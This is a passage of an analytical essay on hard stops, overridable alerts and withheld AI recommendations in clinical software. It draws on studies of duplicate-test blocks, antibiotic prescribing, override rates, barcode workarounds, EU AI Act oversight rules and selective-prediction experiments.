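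The two alerts seem to have run in different hospitals. *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* (Today's Hospitalist, 2014) reports that the clinic used the hard stop at its main campus and soft stops at its regional hospitals. About half of the practitioners at the regional hospitals were in private practice, and many might still hand a written order to a clerk. The clinic did not want that clerk caught between the doctor and a hard stop. Some of the difference between 92.3% and 42.6% may therefore come from the doctors and how they worked.

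The savings also suggest that the two groups differed. If the savings came only from the duplicates each alert prevented, each prevented test saved about $17 under the hard stop and $8 under the Smart Alert. The alerts probably stopped different mixes of tests, so the fourfold difference in savings does not mean the hard stop was four times as effective.

The main campus's history is better evidence that the block itself mattered. The clinic first used a same-day pop-up there that doctors could dismiss, and they ignored it, according to Gary Procop, who helped lead the project. The clinic then switched to the hard stop, which averted more than 90% of duplicate orders. Doctors used the telephone override for only 3% of their orders. Procop explained that if people have to take a few extra steps, "many will live without the duplicate". On his account, the inconvenience of calling was enough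 to deter doctors without persuading them.

Duplicate tests are an easy case for a hard stop because the doctor wants a result, and the Cleveland Clinic's software displayed the most recent one when it blocked the order. The medical staff had also vetted the first dozen tests before the block went live, and when the list grew to nearly 1,300, doctors asked the clinic to remove only a handful. Procop (2014) reports that the block stopped 11,790 duplicate orders in two years, saving $183,586, and that a search found no reports of harm to patients. By contrast, a patient whose doctor gave up at the warfarin pop-up might go without a necessary drug.

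Advice had some effect at the same clinic. Today's Hospitalist reports that when the ordering software began showing physicians the price of tests costing more than $1,000, enough of them changed their minds to save over $90,000 in nine months. For complex genetic tests, the clinic required most doctors to get approval from a physician who routinely used such tests, which saved more than $700,000 in two years. These amounts don't show how much more requiring approval saves than showing the price, because the tests were different and nobody tried the price notice alone on the genetic ones.

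TechTarget describes only one direct comparison as showing no difference, and it concerned emergency patients in physical restraints. A doctor's order to restrain a patient expires, and the doctor must then renew or discontinue it. *Use of a Computerized Forcing Function Improves Performance in Ordering Restraints* (2009) covers three successive six-month periods. In the first, doctors received no computerised reminder. In the second, they received a reminder that they could acknowledge and then ignore. In the third, the computer denied them access until they dealt with the order.

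| | No reminder | Reminder to acknowledge | Computer locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to renew, against no reminder | | 64 minutes shorter | 56 minutes shorter |
| Mean number of restraint orders | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.34 |
| Renewals per hour in restraints | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Median time in restraints, against no reminder | | 45 minutes shorter | 105 minutes shorter |

Doctors renewed the order no faster with the lock than with the reminder. But the rate of renewals nearly quadrupled when the lock replaced the reminder, a statistically significant increase. A reviewer could count this comparison as either no difference or a fourth result favoring hard stops, depending on which outcome they use.

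The benefit to patients is less clear. A renewal may mean that the doctor re-examined the patient and decided that the restraints were still necessary, or only that the doctor wanted to use the computer again. Time in restraints matters more to the patient, and neither reduction in it was statistically significant. The periods also followed one another, so doctors in the third had already had six months of reminders. This lock worked in the opposite direction from the one on warfarin, because it held up the doctor's other work to make the doctor act, and the patient stayed restrained in the meantime.

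Other hospitals have introduced hard stops without a soft-stop group for comparison. Medical Xpress (2019) describes one on a panel of gastrointestinal tests. In the 15 months before the hard stop, 21.5% of orders were inappropriate, compared with 4.9% afterwards. The whole programme, which also included an advisory alert, reduced testing by 46%.

Removing inappropriate tests cannot explain all of that reduction. Suppose the hospital had been running 100 tests, of which 21 or 22 were inappropriate. A fall of 46% leaves 54, and if 4.9% of those are inappropriate, about 51 appropriate tests remain out of the original 78 or 79. About a third of the appropriate tests would have disappeared. This is only a rough check, because the 46% includes the effect of the earlier alert, so it may have a different starting point from the drop in the inappropriate share. Still, it suggests why a hospital should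 count the appropriate orders that disappear after a block as well as the inappropriate ones. Doctors may have replaced some of the missing panels with other tests, since the estimated savings of $168,000 allowed for the cost of alternatives.

ACP Gastroenterology's *Computerized clinical decision support may help reduce unnecessary C. diff testing* (2022) reports on a larger study of hard and soft stops at 15 American hospitals that tried to reduce testing for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Their software applied a stop when the patient had already had the test or had recently taken laxatives, which also cause diarrhoea. Testing fell after the hospitals introduced the stops. This suggests that the approach works beyond a single enthusiastic hospital, but a combined result for both kinds of stop doesn't show how much the hard ones added.

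### Counting favourable studies

Reviews of this literature usually report how many studies had a good result. Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops and found improvement in 79% of those that measured health outcomes and 88% of those that measured process outcomes, such as whether clinicians ordered the right test. (TechTarget gives the two percentages the other way round.) These are percentages of studies, so they don't show how much harm hard stops prevented or how many patients did better.

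The percentage of studies that find a statistically significant improvement doesn't measure how much blocking changes what people do. Suppose ten hospitals hold anticoagulant orders when the kidney test is out of date. At nine large hospitals, the share of patients who start the drug on an old result falls from 20% to 18%, and at the tenth it stays the same. A review that counts significant improvements would find 90% of the studies favourable, although the block hardly changed anything. If the share instead fell from 20% to 5% at all ten hospitals, but seven had too few patients for the change to reach significance, the same count would give 30%, although the block worked well at every hospital.

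The 79% total also depends on what counts as an outcome, so it is not the share of studies in which patients became healthier. TechTarget reports that 11 of 15 studies in the review found better delivery of care, but that only half of the studies on patients' health found an improvement.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), a newer review, covers prescribing alerts in general. Of its 69 studies, 58 (84%) reported better prescribing. Bell and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found a benefit in only 53% of its studies. The earlier reviewers thought that recent studies were less favourable than older ones, but Bell and colleagues did not see that trend in theirs. Because the two reviews covered much the same kind of alert but differed by 31 percentage points, the share of favourable studies is probably not a stable measure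 of how well alerts work.

Results also differed by type of study. Bell and colleagues call an alert interruptive if the clinician has to respond to it, which covers everything from a compulsory click to the nearly hard stop. Among non-randomised studies of interruptive alerts, 38 of 43 (88%) reported better prescribing, compared with 8 of 12 randomised trials (67%). In a before-and-after study, the effect of anything else that changed at the time, such as a new guideline or the end of the influenza season, can be mistaken for the effect of the alert. Only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies in the review allowed for seasonal effects. The randomised trials also had weaknesses. Only two of the 13 clearly concealed which group the next participant would join.

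The nearly hard stop is one of the eight favourable randomised trials. The NSAID trial, in which the required response made no detectable difference, is not among the 69 studies. Adding it would lower the share of favourable randomised trials from 8 of 12 (67%) to 8 of 13 (62%). With so few trials, one omission can shift the share by several percentage points.

Counting the studies that reported an improvement can make the weakest cues look the most effective. All four studies of purely passive alerts reported better prescribing, whereas not all studies of interruptive alerts did. However, none of the four was randomised, and Bell and colleagues still expect interruptive alerts to be more effective because of their design.

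They also separated the results by what the alert was about. Alerts that checked a drug against a laboratory value, the closest match to the kidney example, improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies. Alerts about interactions between drugs improved it in 5 of 10. If that difference is real, the Philadelphia trials tested blocking on one of the less promising kinds of alert. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients, and 7 of those found an improvement. The nearly hard stop counts as a success for prescribing but not for patient outcomes.

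Results were less favourable in primary care. In *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to reduce primary care treatments and tests that do patients little or no good, such as antibiotics for viral infections. Of 28 studies of alerts, 12 had favourable results, 5 had mixed results, 5 found no effect, and none found that alerts made things worse. The other 6 reported no significance test or no numbers at all, and leaving them out raises the favourable share from 43% to 55%.

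Nguyen and colleagues put interruptive and non-interruptive alerts in a single category, so their count can't show whether interruptive alerts worked better. Clinics also rarely used an alert alone. The alert studies used an average of 4.68 strategies each, including training sessions, printed guidance and reports to doctors on their own prescribing. When antibiotic prescriptions fell at one of these clinics, the doctors may have been responding to the alert or to a report comparing them with their colleagues.

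## Overrides, reflex clicks and workarounds

A rule that holds orders will sometimes hold one that should go through. If the patient with the six-month-old kidney test turns out to have a clot in the lung, waiting until the afternoon for a new result may be more dangerous than a dose that is slightly too high. Most blocks therefore come with an override, defined by who may use it, on what grounds, how much effort it takes, how long it lasts, and what record it leaves.

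The hospital might let a senior doctor release the order for a suspected clot by typing a two-sentence justification, which would also go to the pharmacy. This override would cover only the first dose. If it covered every later dose too, the doctor would have switched off the rule for that patient. The pharmacy gets a copy because, if nobody else saw the justifications, the hospital might never learn that some doctors type "urgent" for everyone.

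### Ways past a block

| Override | Who can release the order | Grounds | Effort | Record | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-release | The doctor | None | One click | A click from the doctor's account | The click becomes a reflex |
| Stated reason | The doctor | Anything the box accepts | A few seconds of typing | The reason | A stock phrase opens every block |
| Second person | A pharmacist | Whatever persuades the pharmacist | A call, if someone answers | Two names | The pharmacist approves everything, or is not there |
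| Emergency access | The doctor | An emergency, which somebody checks later | A click now, an explanation afterwards | An entry for a reviewer | Doctors use it daily because nobody reviews it |
| No override | Nobody | None | None | No release to record | Patients come to harm while they wait, or staff find a workaround |

Software can require a reason for an override, but it can't easily check whether the reason is good. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of hospital alerts. The most common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Both can be excellent reasons, but both are easy to give without checking anything. In several of the studies, clinicians chose "other" and typed no explanation.

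A second person's approval adds a judgement only if that person is willing to refuse. Emergency access, which hospitals often call "breaking the glass", lets the doctor proceed at once and be reviewed afterwards, which suits cases where minutes matter. The review can discourage misuse and help correct the rule for future patients, but it can't undo a dose already given.

Designers can easily forget to limit how long an override lasts. Herrmann gives the example of lorries with an automatic brake assistant, which sometimes brakes unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch the assistant off at these junctions and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it resumes and signals that it has done so. (Users of AI agents who switch off approval prompts altogether create the same problem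 as the forgetful lorry driver.)

Herrmann also argues that frequent, similar interventions are a reason to change the system permanently. If doctors override the kidney rule every Sunday because the laboratory is closed, the hospital should change the rule or open the laboratory. Herrmann reached this design principle by analysis, without an experiment.

### A reason that colleagues can read

A large randomised trial tested whether asking clinicians to state a reason for prescribing antibiotics changed what they prescribed. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, enrolled 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They counted antibiotic prescriptions at visits for colds, acute bronchitis and influenza, where antibiotics do little or no good. Each practice received none,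 one, two or all three of the trial's interventions for 18 months.

With "suggested alternatives", the software offered other treatments. With "peer comparison", clinicians received emails comparing their prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. With "accountable justification", clinicians who wanted to prescribe an antibiotic had to respond to a prompt for a written reason. Clinicians were told that the reason would appear in the patient's record as an "antibiotic justification note". They could leave the box empty and still prescribe, but the record would then read "no justification given", and no note would appear if they cancelled the prescription.

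| Intervention | Prescribing rate at the start | Rate after 18 months | Extra fall compared with control practices, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

The control practices also improved, by 11 percentage points. Their clinicians had received education on the prescribing guidelines and knew they were in a study. A before-and-after study of accountable justification would have shown a fall of 18 points, but accountable justification itself contributed about 7 of them.

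Accountable justification was a very weak block, since clinicians could leave the box empty and still prescribe. Most of its effect probably came from the record it left. The warfarin alert that only required an answer was about as easy to get past but had no detectable effect. Perhaps clinicians care more about an answer that their colleagues will read under their name. But the two trials involved different drugs and different kinds of clinic, so the comparison can only suggest this.

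*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes an earlier, smaller randomised pilot of the same three interventions. Prescribing at visits where antibiotics were inappropriate fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but the researchers found no significant relationship between that fall and any of the interventions. All the clinicians had completed an educational module beforehand, and a rate as low as 5.2% left little for a prompt to prevent. Clinicians could get around the prompts by recording a different diagnosis that justifies an antibiotic, but prescribing for all respiratory infections combined also fell, from 38.7% to 24.2%, so relabelling can't explain the whole improvement.

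In the larger trial, the researchers switched the interventions off after 18 months and measured inappropriate prescribing again a year later. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work if adopted long* gives the results, with starting figures slightly different from those in the original trial. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% after accountable justification stopped and from 4.8% to 6.3% after peer comparison stopped. In the control clinics, it fell from about 14% to about 12%. Accountable justification's advantage over the control clinics therefore shrank from about 8 percentage points to 2, and peer comparison's shrank from about 9 to 6.

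According to Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), the researchers suggest that peer comparison made careful prescribing part of clinicians' professional self-image, whereas justification relied on prompts in the record. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* adds that the participants were volunteers from selected clinics, so other clinicians might relapse faster or slower. A hospital that starts requiring a reason should probably plan to keep the requirement, because the habit may not last without the prompt.

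### Overriding the AI and overriding the block

The best-known legal rule on overrides, Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, concerns rejecting an AI's output. It requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button or similar means. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

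If the kidney program is a high-risk system, a doctor who oversees it must therefore be free to order a different dose from the one it recommends. That doesn't entitle the doctor to sign an order held by the hospital's own rule. But if an AI model triggers the hold, the hold is itself an AI output, and a hospital that provided no way to release it would find it hard to show that anybody could disregard or reverse that output. The power to release the order could still belong to a pharmacist rather than the prescribing doctor, since Article 14 gives it to whoever is responsible for oversight.

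Article 14 itself imposes a block for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera with a database. An organisation using one may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, which could exempt some of the most likely users.

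A second reviewer catches more false matches when the two reviewers judge separately. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm a false match only 1% of the time. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always copies it, the figure stays at 10%, although the record lists two reviewers.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices.

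An engineering framework from the same year, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), requires more of a person than Article 14 does. It divides safety-critical projects into small units of work and chooses a form of AI participation for each. Where a unit depends on human judgement, only an identified person with the authority to release its result may do so, and the release must be recorded. If an AI drafted the result, that person must explicitly accept the draft. The record must include the reasons, the evidence the person consulted and everything the AI contributed. Until the organisation has someone with the necessary authority, it may not use AI for that unit. The kidney order held for an absent pharmacist shows why that condition is useful.

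Tan does not claim that the released work is correct, or more likely to be correct than work done without AI. The framework guarantees only that an authorised person released it. Automation bias may lead that person to accept a bad draft, and their signature will look the same as it would on a good one.

### What an override rate measures

A high override rate doesn't prove that a cue has failed, though people often treat it as proof. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, but expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert. Two of the studies, on kidney-related alerts in intensive care, show how misleading the override rate can be.

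| Kidney-related alerts in intensive care | Study of 2009–2011 | Study of 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 74.4% | 97.1% |
| Overrides judged appropriate | 27.0% | 87.5% |
| Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts | 54 | 12 |

The last row multiplies the share of alerts overridden by the share of overrides judged inappropriate, so it is accurate only if the overrides the experts examined were typical. Doctors made far fewer inappropriate overrides in the later study, though a manager who saw only the first row would conclude that they were behaving worse.

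The later alerts still had a serious fault, in that most of the interruptions achieved little. About 85 of every 100 led to an override that the experts considered sound. If these alerts had blocked the order until a pharmacist released it, 85 patients in every 100 might have waited unnecessarily. A high override rate can mean that the trigger is poor, that doctors are ignoring good advice, or both, and each problem needs a different remedy.

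Appropriateness is a better measure, but it has problems too. The experts usually agreed closely, which shows that they applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria may still have been wrong. Some accepted "will monitor as recommended" as a good reason, although doctors do not always carry out the monitoring they promise. The figures also range from 0% to 95% for drug interactions alone. For kidney alerts, the review's summary gives a minimum of 27%, but its table lists an outpatient study at 12%. Only 5 of the 23 studies examined whether patients came to harm, and all 5 found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

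A high override rate does not establish alert fatigue either. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

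Ray and colleagues point out that a tired doctor who has stopped reading alerts should dismiss all types at similar rates, and they cite an outpatient study where this did not happen. Poly and colleagues report that doctors in that study overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 60.2% of drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the interaction overrides. These doctors seem to have misjudged the danger of drug interactions in particular. Showing them fewer interaction alerts might have removed real warnings, whereas explaining the severity of the interactions more clearly could have helped.

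Ray and colleagues would instead measure fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a baseline, after allowing for other causes such as a seasonal rise in workload. Nobody has tested this measure yet. To set the baseline, a hospital would have to judge responses from the first weeks of a new alert, before fatigue could develop. Their review covered only alerts that clinicians were free to answer as they chose, so it provides little evidence about fatigue under hard stops.

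### Reasoned overrides, reflex clicks, postponements and workarounds

Four different responses to a held order can all end with the patient receiving the drug. The software's log often fails to distinguish them.

| Response | In the kidney example | What the log shows | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned override | The doctor decides that a suspected clot can't wait, and orders a new test for tomorrow | An override with a reason | The test appears in the chart the next day |
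| Reflex click | The doctor closes the window without reading it | The same override, perhaps with the same reason | The response took under a second, and the doctor answers every alert alike |
| Postponement | The doctor presses "later" to finish another task | The alert returns | Whether the doctor eventually answers, and how |
| Workaround | The doctor enters the old kidney value under today's date | A new result, and an order that satisfied the rule | The laboratory has no sample from that day |

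A reflex click can have the same outcome as a reasoned override when a doctor dismisses a false alarm without reading it. The difference matters when the alert is correct. Reflex clicks can also make the hospital's records misleading, because a hundred identical override reasons chosen without thought look like strong evidence that the rule is wrong.

Staff can also postpone an alert without accepting or refusing it. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* followed two alerts at seven cancer clinics. The first reminded staff to ask patients about smoking, and the second prompted providers to discuss treatment. The first alert appeared an average of 2.7 times for every time somebody completed it, ranging from 1.0 to 12.7 across clinics. Postponing it took about as long as completing it (52 seconds per visit against 53), and postponing the second alert took longer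 than completing it (67 seconds against 50).

Some of the staff had good reason not to answer. Physicians who reviewed the types of visit considered 696 of the 5,121 visits less relevant to smoking screening. Staff recorded the screening as complete at 24 of those 696 (3%), compared with 63% of the relevant visits. A count of unanswered alerts would not have separated neglect from reasonable decisions to skip screening at less relevant visits.

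In the same study, staff answered the alert by pressing a button labelled "Documented in Flowsheet" at 2,817 visits, but the screening results were in the record at only 1,647. So at least 1,170 of the clicks, or 42%, had no matching documentation. Some staff may have asked the questions and written the answers elsewhere, while others may have pressed the button to dismiss the alert.

Workarounds are the hardest to detect, because a successful one leaves a record that shows full compliance. The classic account is *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008) by Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, who studied five American hospitals. Nurses using these systems scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the drug, and the software checks that they match. The researchers shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed the override log, and they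 identified 15 types of workaround. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, scanners and medication carts, or carried them on belt rings. Some scanned several patients' drugs in advance and took them round together.

If a nurse scans a barcode on the doorframe, the software records the patient as identified even though nobody has checked who is in the bed. This is worse than an override, which would at least have shown that the check was skipped.

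Koppel and colleagues found 31 causes for these workarounds, many unrelated to carelessness. Barcodes were smudged or torn, patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries failed, and the wireless connection dropped, while nurses still had patients waiting for medicine. The study lists the wrong drug, dose and time as possible consequences, but it doesn't measure how often each workaround led to these errors.

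Nurses in these hospitals were also allowed to use overrides, and did so for 10.3% of the medications they recorded and 4.2% of patients, but they still used workarounds. An override is an alternative to a workaround only if it is at least as easy to use. If a hospital makes overriding harder and the override rate then falls, it should check whether nurses are using copied barcodes instead.

### Does every block need an override?

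Many designers hold that nobody should build a block without an override. The argument has five premises:

1. A release condition is only a stand-in for what the designer really wants, so it will sometimes hold an action that should go ahead.
2. In some of those cases, holding the action does serious harm.
3. The person on the spot can usually recognise such a case.
4. Without a permitted override, that person will either let the harm happen or find a workaround.
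5. An override can admit most of the genuine exceptions without also admitting most of the mistakes.

Tan gives good reasons to accept that release conditions are stand-ins. The framework separates a requirement in ordinary language from the version that software can check, and a faultless check may still miss part of the requirement. The hospital wants a dose that is safe for this patient, but it can check only that the test is less than a certain number of months old. For almost any rule about patients, some case will eventually meet the check but not the requirement, or the reverse.

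The harm from a mistaken block depends on the action it stops. The Philadelphia warfarin block delayed or interrupted treatment for four patients, whereas the Cleveland Clinic's block on duplicate tests had no reported harm to patients. Even without an override, a block may do very little damage if nobody urgently needs what it stops.

The premise about the person on the spot is the most doubtful. Reviewers judged the great majority of overrides sound in some studies and very few in others. The person asking for an override is also the one who wants to proceed, and may be tired, hurried or under pressure. In the worst cases, somebody else is directing them, as when a fraudster coaches a bank customer by telephone and the customer types whatever reason the payment screen requires.

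The hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied show that people will find workarounds when a block gets in the way of urgent work, and that providing an override doesn't stop them from doing so. Some blocks, though, have no practical workaround.

Whether an override prevents more harm than it causes depends on how many orders doctors wrongly release and how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a rule blocks 1,000 drug orders, 10 of which are genuine exceptions. Without an override, 10 patients go without a drug they need. An override lets those patients get the drug, but suppose doctors also use it to release 5% of the other 990 orders, about 50 that should have stayed blocked. If every error is equally harmful, the override causes five times as much harm as it prevents. If going without the drug is ten times as harmful as receiving a wrong dose, the override prevents twice as much harm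 as it causes.

By this calculation, the case for an absolute block is also strongest when the harm is catastrophic and irreversible and genuine exceptions are practically non-existent. Vincristine, a cancer drug given into a vein, is almost always fatal if injected into the fluid around the spinal cord, and no patient ever needs it there. Hospitals can block this injection by using spinal needles with connectors that do not fit an ordinary syringe. An override would help no patient, and a tired doctor could kill someone by using it. A senior colleague could also bully a junior one into using it.

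Even a justified block must leave another way to treat the patient. In Tan's framework, if an AI-generated design fails an automatic check, the work passes to a declared fallback, such as a new attempt, manual work or a human adjudicator. For vincristine, the fallback is an injection into a vein. Someone must also have the authority to correct a rule that proves wrong, though not during a patient's treatment.

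The argument therefore shows only that a block without an override needs a safe alternative and almost no exceptions, not that every block needs an override. A block on the anticoagulant order doesn't meet the second condition, because a patient with a suspected clot may need the drug before the laboratory can report. A hospital that holds such orders should let a pharmacist release the first dose and make sure one is available.

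## Withholding a recommendation until a condition is resolved

If a patient's kidney test is out of date, the program can withhold its recommended dose without blocking the doctor's order. The doctor can still prescribe, but without the program's help, for a patient who hasn't had a kidney test in six months and may need careful dosing more than most.

### What can be wrong with a recommendation

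The problem holding back a recommendation may lie in the inputs, the case, the model's uncertainty or the user's state. These problems differ mainly in who can fix them.

| What is wrong | Example | Who can resolve it | How the system can detect that |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input is missing, stale or unreadable | The kidney test is six months old | Whoever supplies the input | A new value arrives, or a photograph passes a quality check |
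| The case lies outside what the model was built for | A dosing model built on adults' records meets a child | Nobody while the patient waits, though the developer might later | It can't, so it has to hand the case over |
| The model is too uncertain | A shape in a wildlife photograph could be an antelope or a bush | A person who judges the case or adds information | The person records a decision, or a new run gives a clearer score |
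| The user is in no state to supervise | A driver is looking at a phone | The user | A camera or sensor registers attention |

Software can easily check a test date, but some inputs are unreadable for reasons nobody in the room can fix. *What Happens When a Diabetic Eye Exam Result is Not Gradable?*, a page from a screening company, lists poorly dilated pupils and cataracts among the causes of unreadable retinal photographs. A nurse can retake a shaky photograph, but retaking it won't help if a cataract is blocking the view. If the software can't tell these problems apart, it will keep prompting for a better photograph even when the patient's cataract makes one impossible.

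A rule can catch some cases outside the model's scope, such as a patient who is too young, but it will miss others. If the laboratory changes how it measures creatinine, the new values may appear normal, and the dosing model will calculate a dose from them with high confidence. Even when the software detects an out-of-scope case, withholding the recommendation effectively leaves the decision to the clinician permanently, because the developer would have to test the model on similar patients before anyone could trust its advice.

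Uncertainty is easier to measure. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, many of them empty because wind or heat had set off the camera. The model gave each photograph a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain an animal, and deferred to a person if the score fell between two thresholds. The researchers used past human labels to find thresholds that made the combined system as accurate as possible while sending people only about 1% of the photographs. They estimated that this would cut human work from 302 hours a month to about three.

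An inattentive user is a different sort of problem, because the system's output may be as good as ever. (Some programs also withhold sound advice from an attentive user until that user has made a first judgement, in order to make the person think.)

### The case for withholding

The argument for withholding a recommendation until somebody resolves the problem has four premises:

1. The advice is unreliable while the condition stands.
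2. People are swayed by the advice even when a warning accompanies it.
3. Somebody can resolve the condition in time.
4. Withholding the advice leads somebody to resolve it.

If the advice is reliable after all, withholding it only deprives the user of help. A warning is enough if people can discount the advice that carries it. Withholding also assumes that the user can resolve the condition and will do so. A doctor who can't get a new test, or doesn't think to order one, loses the program's advice without any benefit.

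### How unreliable the advice is

In the Serengeti work, the model was good at identifying the photographs it was more likely to get wrong. It was correct on 97.8% of the photographs it kept, but only 57.7% of those it deferred on.

But people found the same photographs difficult. When participants judged deferred photographs without seeing the model's prediction, they were right 66.3% of the time on those the model had classified correctly and 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing, on those it had got wrong. A hospital that withholds an AI's diagnosis on difficult cases should check whether its doctors are any better at diagnosing them.

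An out-of-date input is a weaker reason to withhold a recommendation than a near-random prediction. In the earlier example, the dose based on an old kidney test was wrong for only 12 of 100 patients. That may still be too many errors for a drug that can cause bleeding, but the advice is useful, and a doctor working alone from the same test would make the same 12 errors. Hiding the program's dose helps those patients only if the doctor orders a new test or makes a more cautious choice.

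### Whether people can discount flagged advice

Bondi and colleagues then tested what people should see when the model defers. They recruited 198 people online and gave each 80 deferred photographs, 20 under each of four conditions. They chose photographs so that the model was right about exactly half.

| What the participant saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The photograph alone | 58.4% |
| A message that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
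| The model's prediction | About 56% |
| The message and the prediction | About 59% |

(The last two figures are calculated from the researchers' reported averages.) Telling participants that the model had deferred helped, perhaps because they expected a difficult photograph and looked harder. Adding the prediction cancelled most of that benefit, so withholding it beat showing it with a flag by about three percentage points.

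That only partly supports the second premise. On photographs that the model had got wrong, participants who saw its prediction without a deferral message were right 41.9% of the time. Accuracy averaged 50.6% across the other three conditions, one of which showed the same wrong predictions with the message attached. The message seems to have prevented much of the loss in accuracy.

The advantage of hiding predictions also depends on how many of them are wrong. Compared with the photograph alone, an unflagged prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. Based on those figures, showing predictions would raise overall accuracy if more than about 63% of them were right. The experiment was designed so that 50% were right. Among all the photographs the model deferred on, 57.7% of its predictions were right, and showing them at that rate would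 have lowered accuracy by less than one point.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will apply to other data, other uses or participants with more expertise. Their model is also several years old, and a current one would defer on different photographs.

The main successor to this experiment, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), tested 259 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of the three or none. A model scored each disease separately, so the software could hide one score and show the other two.

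Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. A random half saw all the model's scores, while the other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead. The table covers only those scores.

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments given, of those not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
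| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores clearly misled the clinicians. Withholding those scores returned unnecessary treatment to its level without AI, but clinicians still missed as many necessary treatments as they did when shown the wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues point out that a missed treatment may be the worse error in these patients.

One possible explanation is that clinicians took the missing score to mean that the patient did not have the disease. They had to pass a quiz confirming that a deferral did not mean this before they could continue, but they may not have remembered it six patients later. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other diseases. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the researchers did not test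 that difference for significance, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

The improvement from 50% to 55% is less certain than the harm from wrong scores, because the researchers compared each AI group with the no-AI cases but didn't compare the two AI groups with each other. They also used the correct diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. About 11% of the withheld scores were correct, which they intended as a realistic amount of error. A hospital would have to rely on the model's own uncertainty instead, and would probably withhold more correct scores and show more wrong ones.

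Neither experiment let participants resolve a problem to bring the prediction back, for example by retaking the photograph or ordering a test. The results therefore bear on whether people can discount bad advice, but not on whether withholding it leads them to fix the problem.

Showing advice may stop people from looking for the missing information. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that participants almost never declined to answer when they had access to an AI's answer, even with money at stake for accuracy. Payment raised their confidence from 29.6 to 37.7 when they had no AI, but did not change it when they had one. Admitting to not knowing the right dose gives a doctor a reason to order a new kidney test, but a doctor who has just read a dose on the screen may feel no need for one.

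Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that even a wrong AI diagnosis may help by prompting a clinician to run a test or schedule an early follow-up visit, and that experiments which score only the final diagnosis miss this benefit. Similarly, a surprisingly high recommended dose might make a doctor question the kidney result behind it. The wildlife study could not have detected such a benefit, because participants could only label the photograph.

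### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Google's retinal-screening trial in Thailand is a well-known case of an AI that returned no result in everyday care. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught in time. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetes patients and only 200 retinal specialists.

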